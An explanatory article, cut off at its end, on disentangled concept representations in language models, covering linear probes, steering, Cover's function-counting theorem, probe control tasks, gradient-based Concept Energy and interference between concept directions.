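# Disentangled Representations in Language Models: Giving Each Concept Its Own Part of the Activation Space

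## What a language model's activations hold, and what it means to disentangle them

In machine learning, a representation is disentangled when each concept has its own part, which holds all of that concept and nothing of any other. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, represent text as long lists of numbers. One list can hold a sentence's tense, mood, subject and much else. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, want to split these lists into parts that each hold one concept. They disagree about how fully this can be done, and about whether to look for the parts in individual numbers, in combinations of them, or in something more complicated.

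### From text to activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take the sentence "The discredited theory rejected the inconclusive evidence." It is in the past tense, negative in sentiment and about science. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated a present-tense original of it from a set of grammar rules, along with some 382,000 other sentences, so that they would know the voice, tense, sentiment and subject of every one. (The rules explain the odd picture of a theory rejecting evidence.)

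The model looks up a starting vector for each token. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, a few hundred in a small model and many thousands in a large one. You can picture it as an arrow from the origin to a point in a space with that many dimensions. The starting vector does not depend on the surrounding words, so "rejected" has the same one in a report on a court case and a report on a physics experiment.

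Context comes in through the layers. The transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models, is a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the vector it receives:

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention}^{(\ell)} + \text{feedforward}^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is a token's vector after layer $\ell$. The attention term adds information from other tokens, and the feedforward term adds the result of processing this token's vector alone. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) show both as additions to a stream. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. A ten-token sentence in a thirty-layer model therefore has three hundred activations.

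In a model that predicts text from left to right, attention reaches only backwards. The activation for "theory" can hold something about the earlier word "discredited", but activations before "rejected" can hold the past tense only as a guess. Anyone who claims to have located a concept therefore has to name a token and a layer. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) ask for a specific model, layer, definition of the concept and test dataset. The layer matters for sentiment, which studies in their survey found easiest to read and change in the middle layers and harder toward the last.

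A text embedding model instead produces one vector for a whole passage, which a search engine can compare with the vectors of other passages. Embedding models are usually transformers too, and an activation can itself serve as an embedding. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, ran short biographies through BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, and kept a single vector per biography, the activation at a special marker token. Such an embedding has to hold everything about the passage in one vector, whereas a language model can spread what it has computed over many tokens and layers. An embedding is also an end product, while activations are intermediate results, so changing one changes what the later layers compute.

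### Directions, probes and steering

The dot product of two vectors, $\langle b, x \rangle$, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is positive when the vectors point broadly the same way and zero when they are at right angles, or orthogonal. A direction is a vector considered apart from its length. A neuron is a single position in the activation vector, so its direction is that of one coordinate axis. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be built by scaling and adding chosen directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two different ones give a plane. At the last layer, a language model takes the dot product of the activation with a vector for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the results into probabilities for the next token.

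The idea that concepts correspond to directions is older than the transformer. In 2013, Mikolov and co-workers found that in embeddings of single words, the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between "man" and "woman", as if adding the same vector turned a male word into its female counterpart. Lee and colleagues caution that GloVe, a set of word embeddings from 2014, solved 75% of such analogies in early tests but under 30% in a larger one.

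Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, put the idea into a formula. Let $z_i$ be the degree to which concept $i$ is present in a text. The activation is then

$$f = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m$$

where $a_i$ is the representation vector of concept $i$, the direction that the concept adds to the activation when it is present. (Garg and colleagues call $z_i$ a feature. The word is more useful for a part of the activation, usually one direction, that some method puts forward as the carrier of a concept.) If the formula holds, the activation at the end of the example sentence is the past-tense vector plus the negative-sentiment vector plus the science vector, plus contributions from everything else that is true of the text.

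Researchers read a concept from an activation by training a linear probe. They collect activations from texts with and without the concept and fit a probe vector $b_i$ so that the dot product $\langle b_i, f \rangle$, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. They then classify the concept as present if the dot product exceeds a threshold. Researchers change a concept by steering, which means adding a multiple of some vector to the activation partway through the computation and letting the remaining layers run. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began writing about the bridge.

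Under some conditions, reading a concept from a model's activations and changing it there are closely related. Park and co-workers, whose work Lee and colleagues summarise, distinguished three claims about a concept such as gender: the differences between paired words like "king" and "queen" share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. They proved, for the last layer only, that these claims are connected under a suitably redefined dot product.

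A probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts. A probe for science, for example, might have learned only a list of words such as "theory" and "evidence". Researchers guard against this with control tasks, in which they give words random labels and measure how well a probe does. Even a sound probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Elazar and co-workers tested this directly by removing the directions a probe had picked out and measuring how much the model's performance changed.

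### A definition of disentanglement

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, wrote the aim down as a constraint on a concept $c$, a neuron $n$ and a layer $l$:

$$\text{Signal}(c, n) = \text{Signal}(c, l)$$

Rudin and colleagues' constraint is that all of a layer's signal about a concept passes through one neuron. They were writing mostly about image networks, where all the information about lamps would travel through one part of the network and all the information about airplanes through another. The constraint applies equally well to a language model's activations, with a direction or a subspace in place of the neuron.

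Taken literally, the equation can hold even when a concept is stored twice. If one direction fully encodes the past tense and another holds a copy, the first carries as much signal as the whole layer, yet erasing it would leave the tense perfectly readable. Rudin and colleagues clearly mean to exclude this, since they explain that the signal passes only through the chosen neuron. Applied to a single concept, the constraint also doesn't keep other concepts out of that neuron. That requires every other concept to have its own neuron under the same strict reading.

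Naowarat and colleagues state the missing conditions separately. Containment means that the concept's subspace holds the whole concept and none of it remains outside. Isolation, the only condition they call disentanglement, means that the subspace holds nothing of other concepts and removing it leaves them intact. Each condition has two measures, and all four come from training classifiers. The measures work as follows when the concept is the past tense and the other concept is sentiment.

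| Condition | Measure | What to compute | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Retention | Accuracy in telling the tense from the tense subspace alone | As good as from the whole activation |
| Containment | Leakage | Accuracy in telling the tense from everything outside that subspace | No better than always guessing the commoner tense |
| Isolation | Purity | Error rate in telling the sentiment from the tense subspace | As bad as always guessing the commonest sentiment |
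| Isolation | Collateral damage | Error rate in telling the sentiment once the tense subspace is gone | No worse than from the whole activation |

Many studies of concept geometry have looked for subspaces with high retention without checking how much information about the concept remains outside them. This omission can be serious. In BERT, the gender of a biography's subject could be predicted with 99.3% accuracy from a probe's subspace, and still with 98.7% accuracy from everything outside it.

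Whether a representation is disentangled depends on the concepts and data being considered. An activation may represent tense separately from sentiment but mix both with formality. If every science sentence in a dataset were negative and no other sentence were, no method could distinguish the science topic from negative sentiment without further assumptions. Mueller and colleagues make this point about completely correlated concepts and add that, in theory, a couple of exceptions in the data are enough to make separation possible.

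### A perfect classifier that mixes two concepts

Classifying concepts well is much easier than separating them. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, past tense adds the vector (1, 0) to it, and negative sentiment adds (0.4, 1). A simple probe uses only the first number, which is the activation's component along the direction (1, 0), and classifies the text as past tense when that number exceeds 0.7.

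| Sentence | Activation | Reading along (1, 0) | Reading along (1, −0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present, not negative | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Present, negative | (0.4, 1) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Past, not negative | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Past, negative | (1.4, 1) | 1.4 | 1 |

The simple probe classifies all four kinds of sentence correctly, but its reading rises by 0.4 whenever a sentence is negative, whatever the tense. Garg and colleagues call this interference and measure it as the dot product of one concept's probe vector with another concept's representation vector, which here is 0.4. With a threshold, the classifications stay correct only while the error is small. If being about science also raised the first number by 0.4, the probe would read 0.8 for a negative present-tense sentence about science and misclassify it.

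Reading along (1, −0.4) removes the problem, because that vector is orthogonal to (0.4, 1). Garg and colleagues give a similar example with cats and happiness, whose representation vectors are not orthogonal. An exact reading doesn't require them to be, but it does require each probe vector to be orthogonal to the other concept's representation vector.

However, the better probe is worse for steering. In this example, the second number measures sentiment exactly, so adding (1, −0.4) to put a sentence into the past tense also lowers its negativity by 0.4, whereas adding (1, 0) changes only the tense. The right vector for reading a concept can therefore differ from the right one for changing it, even when the formula for the activation holds exactly.

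Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same split in image classifiers. They used three sets of images in which they could switch a concept on and off, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion, so they knew the concept's true direction. They compared two estimates of it, the weight vector of a linear classifier and the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. The classifier's weight vector was better at separating images with the concept from images without it, but it pointed further from the true direction because its weights also cancel out unrelated variation. Pahde and colleagues treat this tilt as a defect, and it is one for steering, but it also makes the classifier accurate for reading. The difference of averages can mix concepts. If most past-tense sentences in the data also express negative sentiment, the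 past-tense vector will contain some of the sentiment vector.

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) point out in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* that directions can also mislead because of how the activations are distributed. If all the activations lie in one region far from the origin, the directions from the origin to any two groups of them are almost the same, even if the groups are unrelated. Subtracting the average activation fixes this. But if the activations form a long, thin cloud, two unrelated groups toward the same end can still seem to share a direction after the subtraction.

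A single neuron in an ordinary image network can mix several concepts. Rudin and colleagues reproduce an example of one that is highly active for both dining tables and Greek-style buildings. They also note that training a network to classify every concept correctly would not solve this, because the neurons for different concepts could each classify accurately and still have correlated activations.

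A deeper reason to doubt probes is that they can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) drew random pairs of numbers, passed each pair through fixed random cosine functions and then through a small network with random weights, and trained a linear probe to recover the pair from the network's outputs. With about a hundred outputs, the probe succeeded almost perfectly. This is possible because almost any smooth function of the input can be written as a weighted sum of other functions of the input, if those are varied enough.

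To distinguish such a jumble from a representation that centres on the pair, they reversed the test and measured how much of the variation in the outputs the pair could account for. The pair accounted for about 20% in the random network and over 99% in a network they had trained with a penalty on large weights, although probes did equally well on both. Six pretrained vision models fell between these extremes on this kind of test.

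A single concept in a language model could hardly account for most of an activation that it shares with thousands of others, so the raw percentage it accounts for means little. A more useful measure compares this percentage with the most that any single direction could account for, which Kutluozen and colleagues also compute. A low score would show that the probe had found something that makes up only a little of the activation, but a high score would not prove that the concept has its own part of the activation space.

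### What people want from separate parts

The simplest use of disentangled activations is to interpret what a network is doing. In an example from Rudin and colleagues, a network classifies a photograph as a bedroom, and the neurons for "bed" and "lamp" show why. If those neurons also responded to several other things, their activity would explain little about the classification.

Separate parts also make it easier to check whether a model relies on irrelevant features. Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to a small share of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset, which encouraged the network to treat a timestamp as a sign of cancer. Someone with a clean direction for the timestamp can test whether a diagnosis depends on the timestamp. If the direction also captures the look of the lesion, the same test could raise a false alarm or miss a real dependence.

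Concepts need to be separated most cleanly when the goal is to change a model. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for biographies to make a profession classifier less biased, which is useful only if the vectors still contain information about the profession. Mueller and colleagues argue that the independence of concepts limits how far steering can be trusted to work the same way in a new setting. In their tests, steering one feature often affected several concepts.

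Researchers have pursued these aims through four properties of activations, each distinct from disentanglement. Two groups of activations are linearly separable if a flat boundary divides them without error, as the threshold of 0.7 does in the example. Linear separability is enough for a probe to classify them. If the groups are also far apart, it takes more interference to push a reading across the boundary. Sparsity means that only a few concepts are active in any one text, which limits how many sources of interference add up at once. If a concept is confined to a subspace, researchers can inspect or remove that subspace. The subspace may need more than one dimension because some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two.

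## Linear separability: when a flat boundary can pick out a concept

A concept is linearly separable if a weighted sum and a threshold can tell activations with the concept from activations without it. Researchers who use linear probes argue that the concepts a model has learned should be linearly separable, and that linear methods should be able to pull them apart. They reason that later layers read activations mainly through weighted sums, so training favours concepts that a weighted sum can extract. The premise about later layers is nearly right and the one about training has some support, but the conclusion goes further than either. Separability is also easy to find where it has no significance.

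### How later layers read an activation

A feedforward layer first computes many weighted sums of the activation, each with its own weights. It then applies a simple function to each sum. The common choice, ReLU, changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A second set of weights turns the results into a vector, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Işık's *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition* (2026), a set of Stanford slides, follows the name "Michael Jordan" through such a layer. One weighted sum is high if the activation contains "Michael", another if it contains "Jordan" and a third if it contains the full name. The second set of weights then adds a vector for playing basketball.

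Attention also starts from weighted sums, and so does next-token prediction at the last layer. The first premise therefore describes the start of nearly every step fairly well, although most models rescale an activation before a layer uses it, and attention multiplies numbers that come from two different activations.

However, a layer can combine several weighted sums. Consider the property of being either in the past tense or negative, but not both, which logicians call an exclusive or. In the example with two-number activations, the sentences with this property are at (1, 0) and (0.4, 1), and the sentences without it are at (0, 0) and (1.4, 1). Both pairs have the same midpoint, (0.7, 0.5), and the value of a weighted sum at a midpoint is the average of its values at the two ends. If a weighted sum were above the threshold for both sentences with the property and below it for both sentences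 without it, its value at the shared midpoint would have to be both above and below the threshold. This is impossible, so no flat boundary picks out the exclusive or.

Two neurons can nevertheless compute it. Let $p$ be 1 for the past tense and 0 otherwise, and let $n$ be 1 for negative sentiment and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{ReLU}(p + n) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(p + n - 1)$$

is 1 when exactly one of the two concepts is present and 0 in the other cases. A layer can therefore make use of a property that no linear probe could have read from its input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a definition from Prieto and co-workers that allows for such cases. It distinguishes features whose values a linear decoder can recover to within a chosen error from features that only a nonlinear decoder can recover. A later layer may also use a feature without recovering its value that accurately.

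Separability alone may also not be enough for the next layer to combine concepts. Two groups can be separable and still lie extremely close to the boundary. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) points out that when the gap is this small, there may be no feedforward layer that makes "both concepts are present" and "at least one is present" separable in its output. Concepts that a weighted sum can read with a small error on every input don't have this problem. So the fact that layers read through weighted sums is a reason to expect accurate linear readings of concepts that many later computations use, and a weaker reason to expect them for a concept that only one later layer uses.

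### How many labellings a flat boundary can reproduce

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how often a flat boundary succeeds when the labels are arbitrary. Suppose there are $N$ activations of $d$ numbers each, and someone labels every one of them "yes" or "no". There are $2^N$ ways to do this. If the points are in general position, which means that no $d+1$ of them lie on a single flat boundary, the number of labellings that some flat boundary reproduces is

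$$C(N, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

Cover's own formula, restated in *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023), applies to boundaries through the origin, and its sum stops at $d-1$. A free threshold works like one extra dimension. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) derives the version with a threshold as an upper bound for any set of points, whether or not they are in general position.

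The formula comes from adding points one at a time, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains. Take a separable labelling of the existing points and add a new point. If one of the separating boundaries can pass exactly through the new point, a slight shift either way gives that point either label, so one labelling becomes two. If none can, the existing labels force the new one. A boundary that has to pass through a given point loses one dimension of freedom, so the number of labellings that double is the count for one dimension fewer:

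$$C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d-1)$$

The case of four points in a plane can be checked by hand. Three points in a plane allow all 8 labellings, but three points on a line allow only 6, because a single cut can't separate the middle point from both its neighbours. Four points in a plane therefore allow 8 + 6 = 14 of the 16 labellings. A boundary can leave all four example sentences on one side (2 labellings), single out any one of them (8), or divide them by tense or by sentiment (4). It can't produce the other two labellings, which are the exclusive or and its opposite.

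In a space with thousands of dimensions, failure becomes much rarer. The smallest LLaMA 2 model, from Meta, has activations of 4,096 numbers.

| Points in general position, 4,096 dimensions | Labellings that a flat boundary reproduces |
|---|---|
| Up to 4,097 | All |
| 4,098 | All but two |
| 8,000 | About 98% |
| 8,194 | Exactly half |
| 8,400 | About 1% |

The percentages for 8,000 and 8,400 follow from an approximation that the lecture note *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives for large numbers of points. The change from nearly all to nearly none happens over only a few hundred points around 8,194, which is twice the number of adjustable values in the probe (4,096 weights and a threshold).

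Real activations may not be in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, argue that this assumption usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. They divide such data into pieces, assume general position only within each piece, and find that the halfway point is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any piece spans. If every activation lay in one of several 50-dimensional subspaces, the halfway point would fall from 8,194 points to about 100. The dimensions spanned include those along which the data barely vary, so activations that lie only near a low-dimensional subspace can still give a probe thousands of usable dimensions.

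### Held-out accuracy and control tasks

If a model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe that perfectly separates 3,000 training sentences by tense is no evidence that the activations encode tense. If the activations are in general position, the probe could fit random labels just as well. The relevant measure is the probe's accuracy on sentences it wasn't trained on.

Cover's recursion also gives the share of separable labellings that leave the next point's label undetermined, which is $C(N, d-1)/C(N, d)$. In 4,096 dimensions this share is 100% for up to 4,096 examples, still about 98% for 8,194, and about one in nine for 41,000. A probe can still predict new labels well for a real concept such as tense, because the labelling isn't arbitrary. When a probe trained on a few thousand sentences gets 95% of new ones right, the success comes from a regularity in the activations,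 because the training labels alone would not have determined those answers.

A probe may do well on held-out sentences simply because it has memorised words that appear in them again. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure how much a probe could achieve through such memorisation. They worked with part-of-speech tagging, in which every word receives one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it fixed, so "rejected" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Because these tags follow no linguistic rule, a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

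Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo and on an untrained network of the same kind. ELMo is a 2018 language model that predates the main transformer models and computes two layers of context-dependent vectors. All the probes in the table learned from about 40,000 sentences.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
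| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The linear probe and the probe with a hidden layer are about equally accurate, but the second probe's 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo because that probe could learn almost any tag for any word. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right. Cover's count makes this less surprising, because a fairly small number of common words make up much of any text, and a linear probe can easily fit arbitrary labels for a small number of points in a high-dimensional space.

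Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Layer 1 gave slightly better accuracy than layer 2, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that it represented parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest instead that word identity is easier to read from layer 1. A linear probe on the untrained network, which has learned no grammar, came within a point of the accuracy of the same probe on layer 2, but their selectivity differed by more than ten points.

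A less powerful probe can be more informative. When Hewitt and Liang shrank the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, the probe's accuracy on real tags stayed almost the same, at 97.2%, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't help consistently. The probe with a hidden layer tended to tag "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct singular tag. They hypothesized that the stronger probe combined two separate signs, that the word is a name and that it ends in "s", into a conclusion that the activations themselves did not contain.

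Two papers raise good objections to control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed tag removes the ambiguity of real language, in which "run" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best possible model for a control task simply memorises each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for unknown words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which selectivity gave the wrong ranking. Its method reads a property by putting a trained prompt in front of the text instead of training a separate classifier. Selectivity ranked this method below both a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer, although the paper's other tests showed the opposite. The paper traces the conflict to Hewitt and Liang's assumption that random tags are unrelated to the activations. Activations encode which word they belong to, and in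 a control task the word determines the tag.

Low selectivity therefore shows only that a probe could have memorised its answers. With tense, for example, word identity does carry much of the information, since "rejected" is nearly always past. More convincing tests use words whose label changes with the context, or hold out whole sets of words instead of sentences. Claims about the shape of concept representations also need random baselines. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues used random controls and got results similar to those of a prize-winning paper on concept geometry.

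### Which concepts turn out to be separable

A flat boundary can pick out many concepts in held-out text. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, a single direction captured most of the sentiment across a range of models and tasks, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. Intervening along this direction also changed what the models did with film reviews, a causal effect that a probe alone cannot show.

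*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) compares activations for six scientific topics in 11 models that predict text from left to right. The paper's first version, *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, specifies 12 layers per model. The topics consistently occupied low-dimensional subspaces that flat boundaries could separate, and the separation was clearer in deeper layers. It was also clearer under prompts that called for structured reasoning or aligned behaviour, even when the surface content stayed the same.

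The result for prompts is more informative because vocabulary explains less when the content is the same and only the kind of response differs. Texts about different sciences use different words, so a list of technical terms would tell many of them apart without a language model. Saglam and colleagues also built a filter for malicious requests, which substantially raised the rate at which models refused them. The filter was a nonlinear probe on the last layer, so its success shows that the layer contains information that distinguishes malicious requests, but not that a flat boundary could separate them from other requests.

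The term "low-dimensional" also needs care. Dimension is commonly measured by finding the directions along which activations vary most, the principal components, and counting how many account for, say, 90% of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured 65,705 activations from 88 articles in Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 768-number activations. In layers 3 to 7, a single component accounted for between 91% and 93% of the variance, compared with about 4% to 5% in untrained copies of the network. By the 90% rule, the trained model's activations in these layers would be one-dimensional, but a single dimension could hardly support the model's predictions. Most of what distinguishes one text from another must therefore lie in the remaining variance.

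Some properties are barely readable by linear means at all. Yupei Wang and colleagues, in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained probes on Pythia-1B to predict statistics of the training language. At the best layer, a probe accounted for 89% of the variation in how common a token is. For how much more or less likely a token becomes because of the word two places back, once the word directly before it is known, the best figure was 18%. This is a property that a good predictor of text would seem to need. The model may compute it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, or spread it over several activations, or never compute it as a separate quantity. A failed probe doesn't distinguish these possibilities. (A concept can also need several directions at once, in which case a probe for one direction finds only part of it.)

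### Whether training acts on the directions that probes find

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical argument that training pushes language models to represent concepts linearly. They use a simplified model of text in which hidden yes-or-no concepts determine the next token. In this model, they prove that the push comes from the combination of the standard training objective, which rewards a high probability for the correct next token, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which tends to settle on some solutions over others that fit equally well. Networks trained on data from the simplified model did develop linear representations, and some of the theory's predictions also held in LLaMA 2. Real text has many more kinds of dependence than the simplified model, so the proof shows that this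 pressure can exist but not how strong it is.

Wang and colleagues measured the pressure more directly, in two models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. For each activation they computed the gradient $g$ of the prediction error, which is the direction of change that would raise the error fastest. They then worked out what share of the gradients' squared length fell inside the subspace that a probe had found for a concept. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this subspace, the share is

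$$\pi = \frac{\sum \lVert U^\top g \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert g \rVert^2}$$

A random subspace with $k$ of the $d$ dimensions would receive a share of $k/d$ on average. Wang and colleagues take the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of $\pi$ to $k/d$, so each doubling of the ratio adds one. They then subtract the same quantity for a probe trained on a control task and call the difference Concept Energy.

For example, the part-of-speech probe uses 15 of the 1,024 directions in Pythia-410M, so a random subspace of that size would receive about 1.5% of the gradient. Suppose the real subspace received 6% and the control subspace 3%. The real subspace would score 2 and the control 1, giving a Concept Energy of 1. Prediction errors would then be twice as sensitive to the part-of-speech directions as memorised word labels could explain.

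They computed this for 12 properties, including parts of speech, grammatical relations, types of named entity and word statistics, at 19 points during training. In Pythia-1B, Concept Energy was positive in 59% of the combinations of property, layer and time during the first 32 training steps, and in 90% from step 64 on. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 55% and 87%. Training affects the directions that probes find, and by more than vocabulary alone would explain.

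The timing results are less secure. Concept Energy first peaked before the steepest rise in probe selectivity for 11 of the 12 properties in Pythia-410M and 9 of the 12 in Pythia-1B, which suggests that the gradients act on a concept's subspace before a probe can read the concept well. But this depends on treating the first peak as the relevant moment, and nearly half of the curves had more than one peak. When Wang and colleagues instead used the point at which half of the total positive Concept Energy had accumulated, it came before the rise in selectivity for only 4 of the 12 properties in each model, coincided with it for 5, and came later for 3. The evidence that the gradients fall on these subspaces is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that they do so before the concept becomes readable is mixed.

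### Separable concepts that are mixed or unused

Suppose training does make tense linearly separable. Tense may still have a different direction in negative sentences than in others. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study this possibility with two concepts, which in their case are shape and colour. With tense and sentiment instead, let $t$ be 1 for past and −1 for present, and let $s$ be 1 for negative and −1 otherwise. The average activation for each combination can always be written as

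$$f = g_0 + t\,g_T + s\,g_S + ts\,g_X$$

The last term belongs to neither concept alone. Its sign depends on whether $t$ and $s$ agree, so it is the exclusive or again, now with a direction of its own. The step from present to past is $2(g_T + g_X)$ in negative sentences and $2(g_T - g_X)$ in the others. Yang and colleagues measure how well these two steps agree by the cosine of the angle between them, $\alpha$, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. If $g_T$ and $g_X$ are orthogonal,

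$$\alpha = \frac{1 - \nu}{1 + \nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\lVert g_X \rVert^2}{\lVert g_T \rVert^2}$$

In one example, each activation consists of three numbers, $(t, s, 2ts)$. The first number gives the tense exactly, so tense is linearly separable. All 16 labellings of the four combinations of $t$ and $s$ are separable, as Cover's formula implies for four points in three dimensions. Here $\nu = 4$ and $\alpha = -0.6$. If the training data contain only negative sentences, the step from present to past points along $(1, 0, 2)$, and a probe that uses this direction gets the tense wrong for every sentence that is not negative.

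| Sentence | Activation | Reading along (1, 0, 0) | Reading along (1, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past, negative | (1, 1, 2) | 1 | 5 |
| Present, negative | (−1, 1, −2) | −1 | −5 |
| Past, not negative | (1, −1, −2) | 1 | −3 |
| Present, not negative | (−1, −1, 2) | −1 | 3 |

When readings vary randomly, even milder disagreement between the directions raises the error rate. Yang and colleagues show that, for roughly bell-shaped noise, a probe carried over from one context to the other has an error rate of about $\Phi(-r\alpha)$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $r$ is half the distance between the two groups in the new context divided by the spread of the readings. With $r = 2$, the probe is wrong 2% of the time if the directions agree perfectly ($\alpha = 1$), 16% if $\alpha = 0.5$, and 50% if they are at right angles ($\alpha = 0$).

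How well the directions agree after training depends on the data. For a simple network without nonlinear functions, Yang and colleagues prove that $\alpha$ ends up at

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}$$

where $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ are the values of $\nu$ for the network's inputs and for the outputs it has to learn. The agreement is perfect if either of them is zero, as when a network has to output shape and colour as two separate labels. If both are 1/4, $\alpha$ is only 0.6. Next-token prediction is unlikely to meet the condition for perfect agreement, since the right next word can depend on tense and sentiment in combination.

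Nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which let a network compute more than weighted sums, weaken the agreement further. Yang and colleagues proved this for very wide networks and found the same effect in DINOv3, an image model, and Gemma 4, an open language model from Google. Removing the nonlinear functions brought the directions closer together and made linear probes work better in new contexts.

Linear methods can only partly separate concepts. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* averages the activations of the very large model DeepSeek-V3 over sentences that share a grammatical structure, and separately over sentences that share a meaning. Subtracting a structure's average from a sentence's vector made the vector much less similar to those of other sentences with that structure, and subtracting a meaning's average did the same for sentences with that meaning. The paper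 concludes that syntax and meaning are encoded at least partly linearly.

A model may also leave a separable concept unused. Wang and colleagues warn against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept, because it measures where the gradients of the prediction error fall, not what the model relies on. In Pythia-410M, they found that a verb's number (singular or plural) became much easier to read from the activations before the model made its largest gain in choosing the right form. Their probe, which predicted the number from the words before the verb, gained selectivity fastest at around step 300 of training. The model's preference for grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones rose fastest only at around step 1,400.

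## Far apart: how much distance concepts need and how many fit

A flat boundary can divide two groups of activations even if they almost touch, so researchers often also want concepts to be "far apart". This can mean that activations with a concept lie far from activations without it, that different concepts have orthogonal directions, or that one concept's presence has little effect on the reading of another (low interference). Reading concepts accurately depends on low interference, and this requirement also limits how many concepts a model can store.

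### Three kinds of distance

The distance between two groups matters only relative to their spread. Suppose a probe for the past tense outputs 1 on average for past-tense texts and 0 for the others, and the threshold is 0.5. If the outputs in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, fewer than one text in a million falls on the wrong side. If the standard deviation is 0.5, about 16% do. Multiplying every activation and the threshold by ten would move the groups ten times as far apart without changing either error rate.

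Orthogonality depends only on the angle between vectors. Researchers usually measure it between two concepts' representation vectors, whereas interference involves one concept's probe vector and the other's representation vector. Zero interference is the same as orthogonality if each concept's probe and representation vectors are identical, but otherwise the two can differ greatly.

For example, let past tense add (1, 0) to an activation and let negative sentiment add (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6, so the angle between them is about 53 degrees. The probe vectors (1, −0.75) for tense and (0, 1.25) for sentiment still read both concepts exactly.

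| Sentence | Activation | Tense reading | Sentiment reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present, not negative | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Past, not negative | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Present, negative | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 |
| Past, negative | (1.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 |

The overlap gives both probe vectors a length of 1.25, so they amplify random noise in the activation by a quarter. For two representation vectors of length 1 whose dot product is $c$, exact probes need a length of $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$. At $c = 0.99$ this is about 7, so concepts with nearly the same direction can be read in principle, but the readings are very sensitive to noise.

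### More concepts than dimensions

A space of $d$ dimensions can contain at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions. Tilting the probes doesn't get around this limit. If we added a third concept to the two in the example, the tense probe would have to be orthogonal to two different directions in a plane, and only the zero vector is orthogonal to both. With more concepts than dimensions, some interference is unavoidable.

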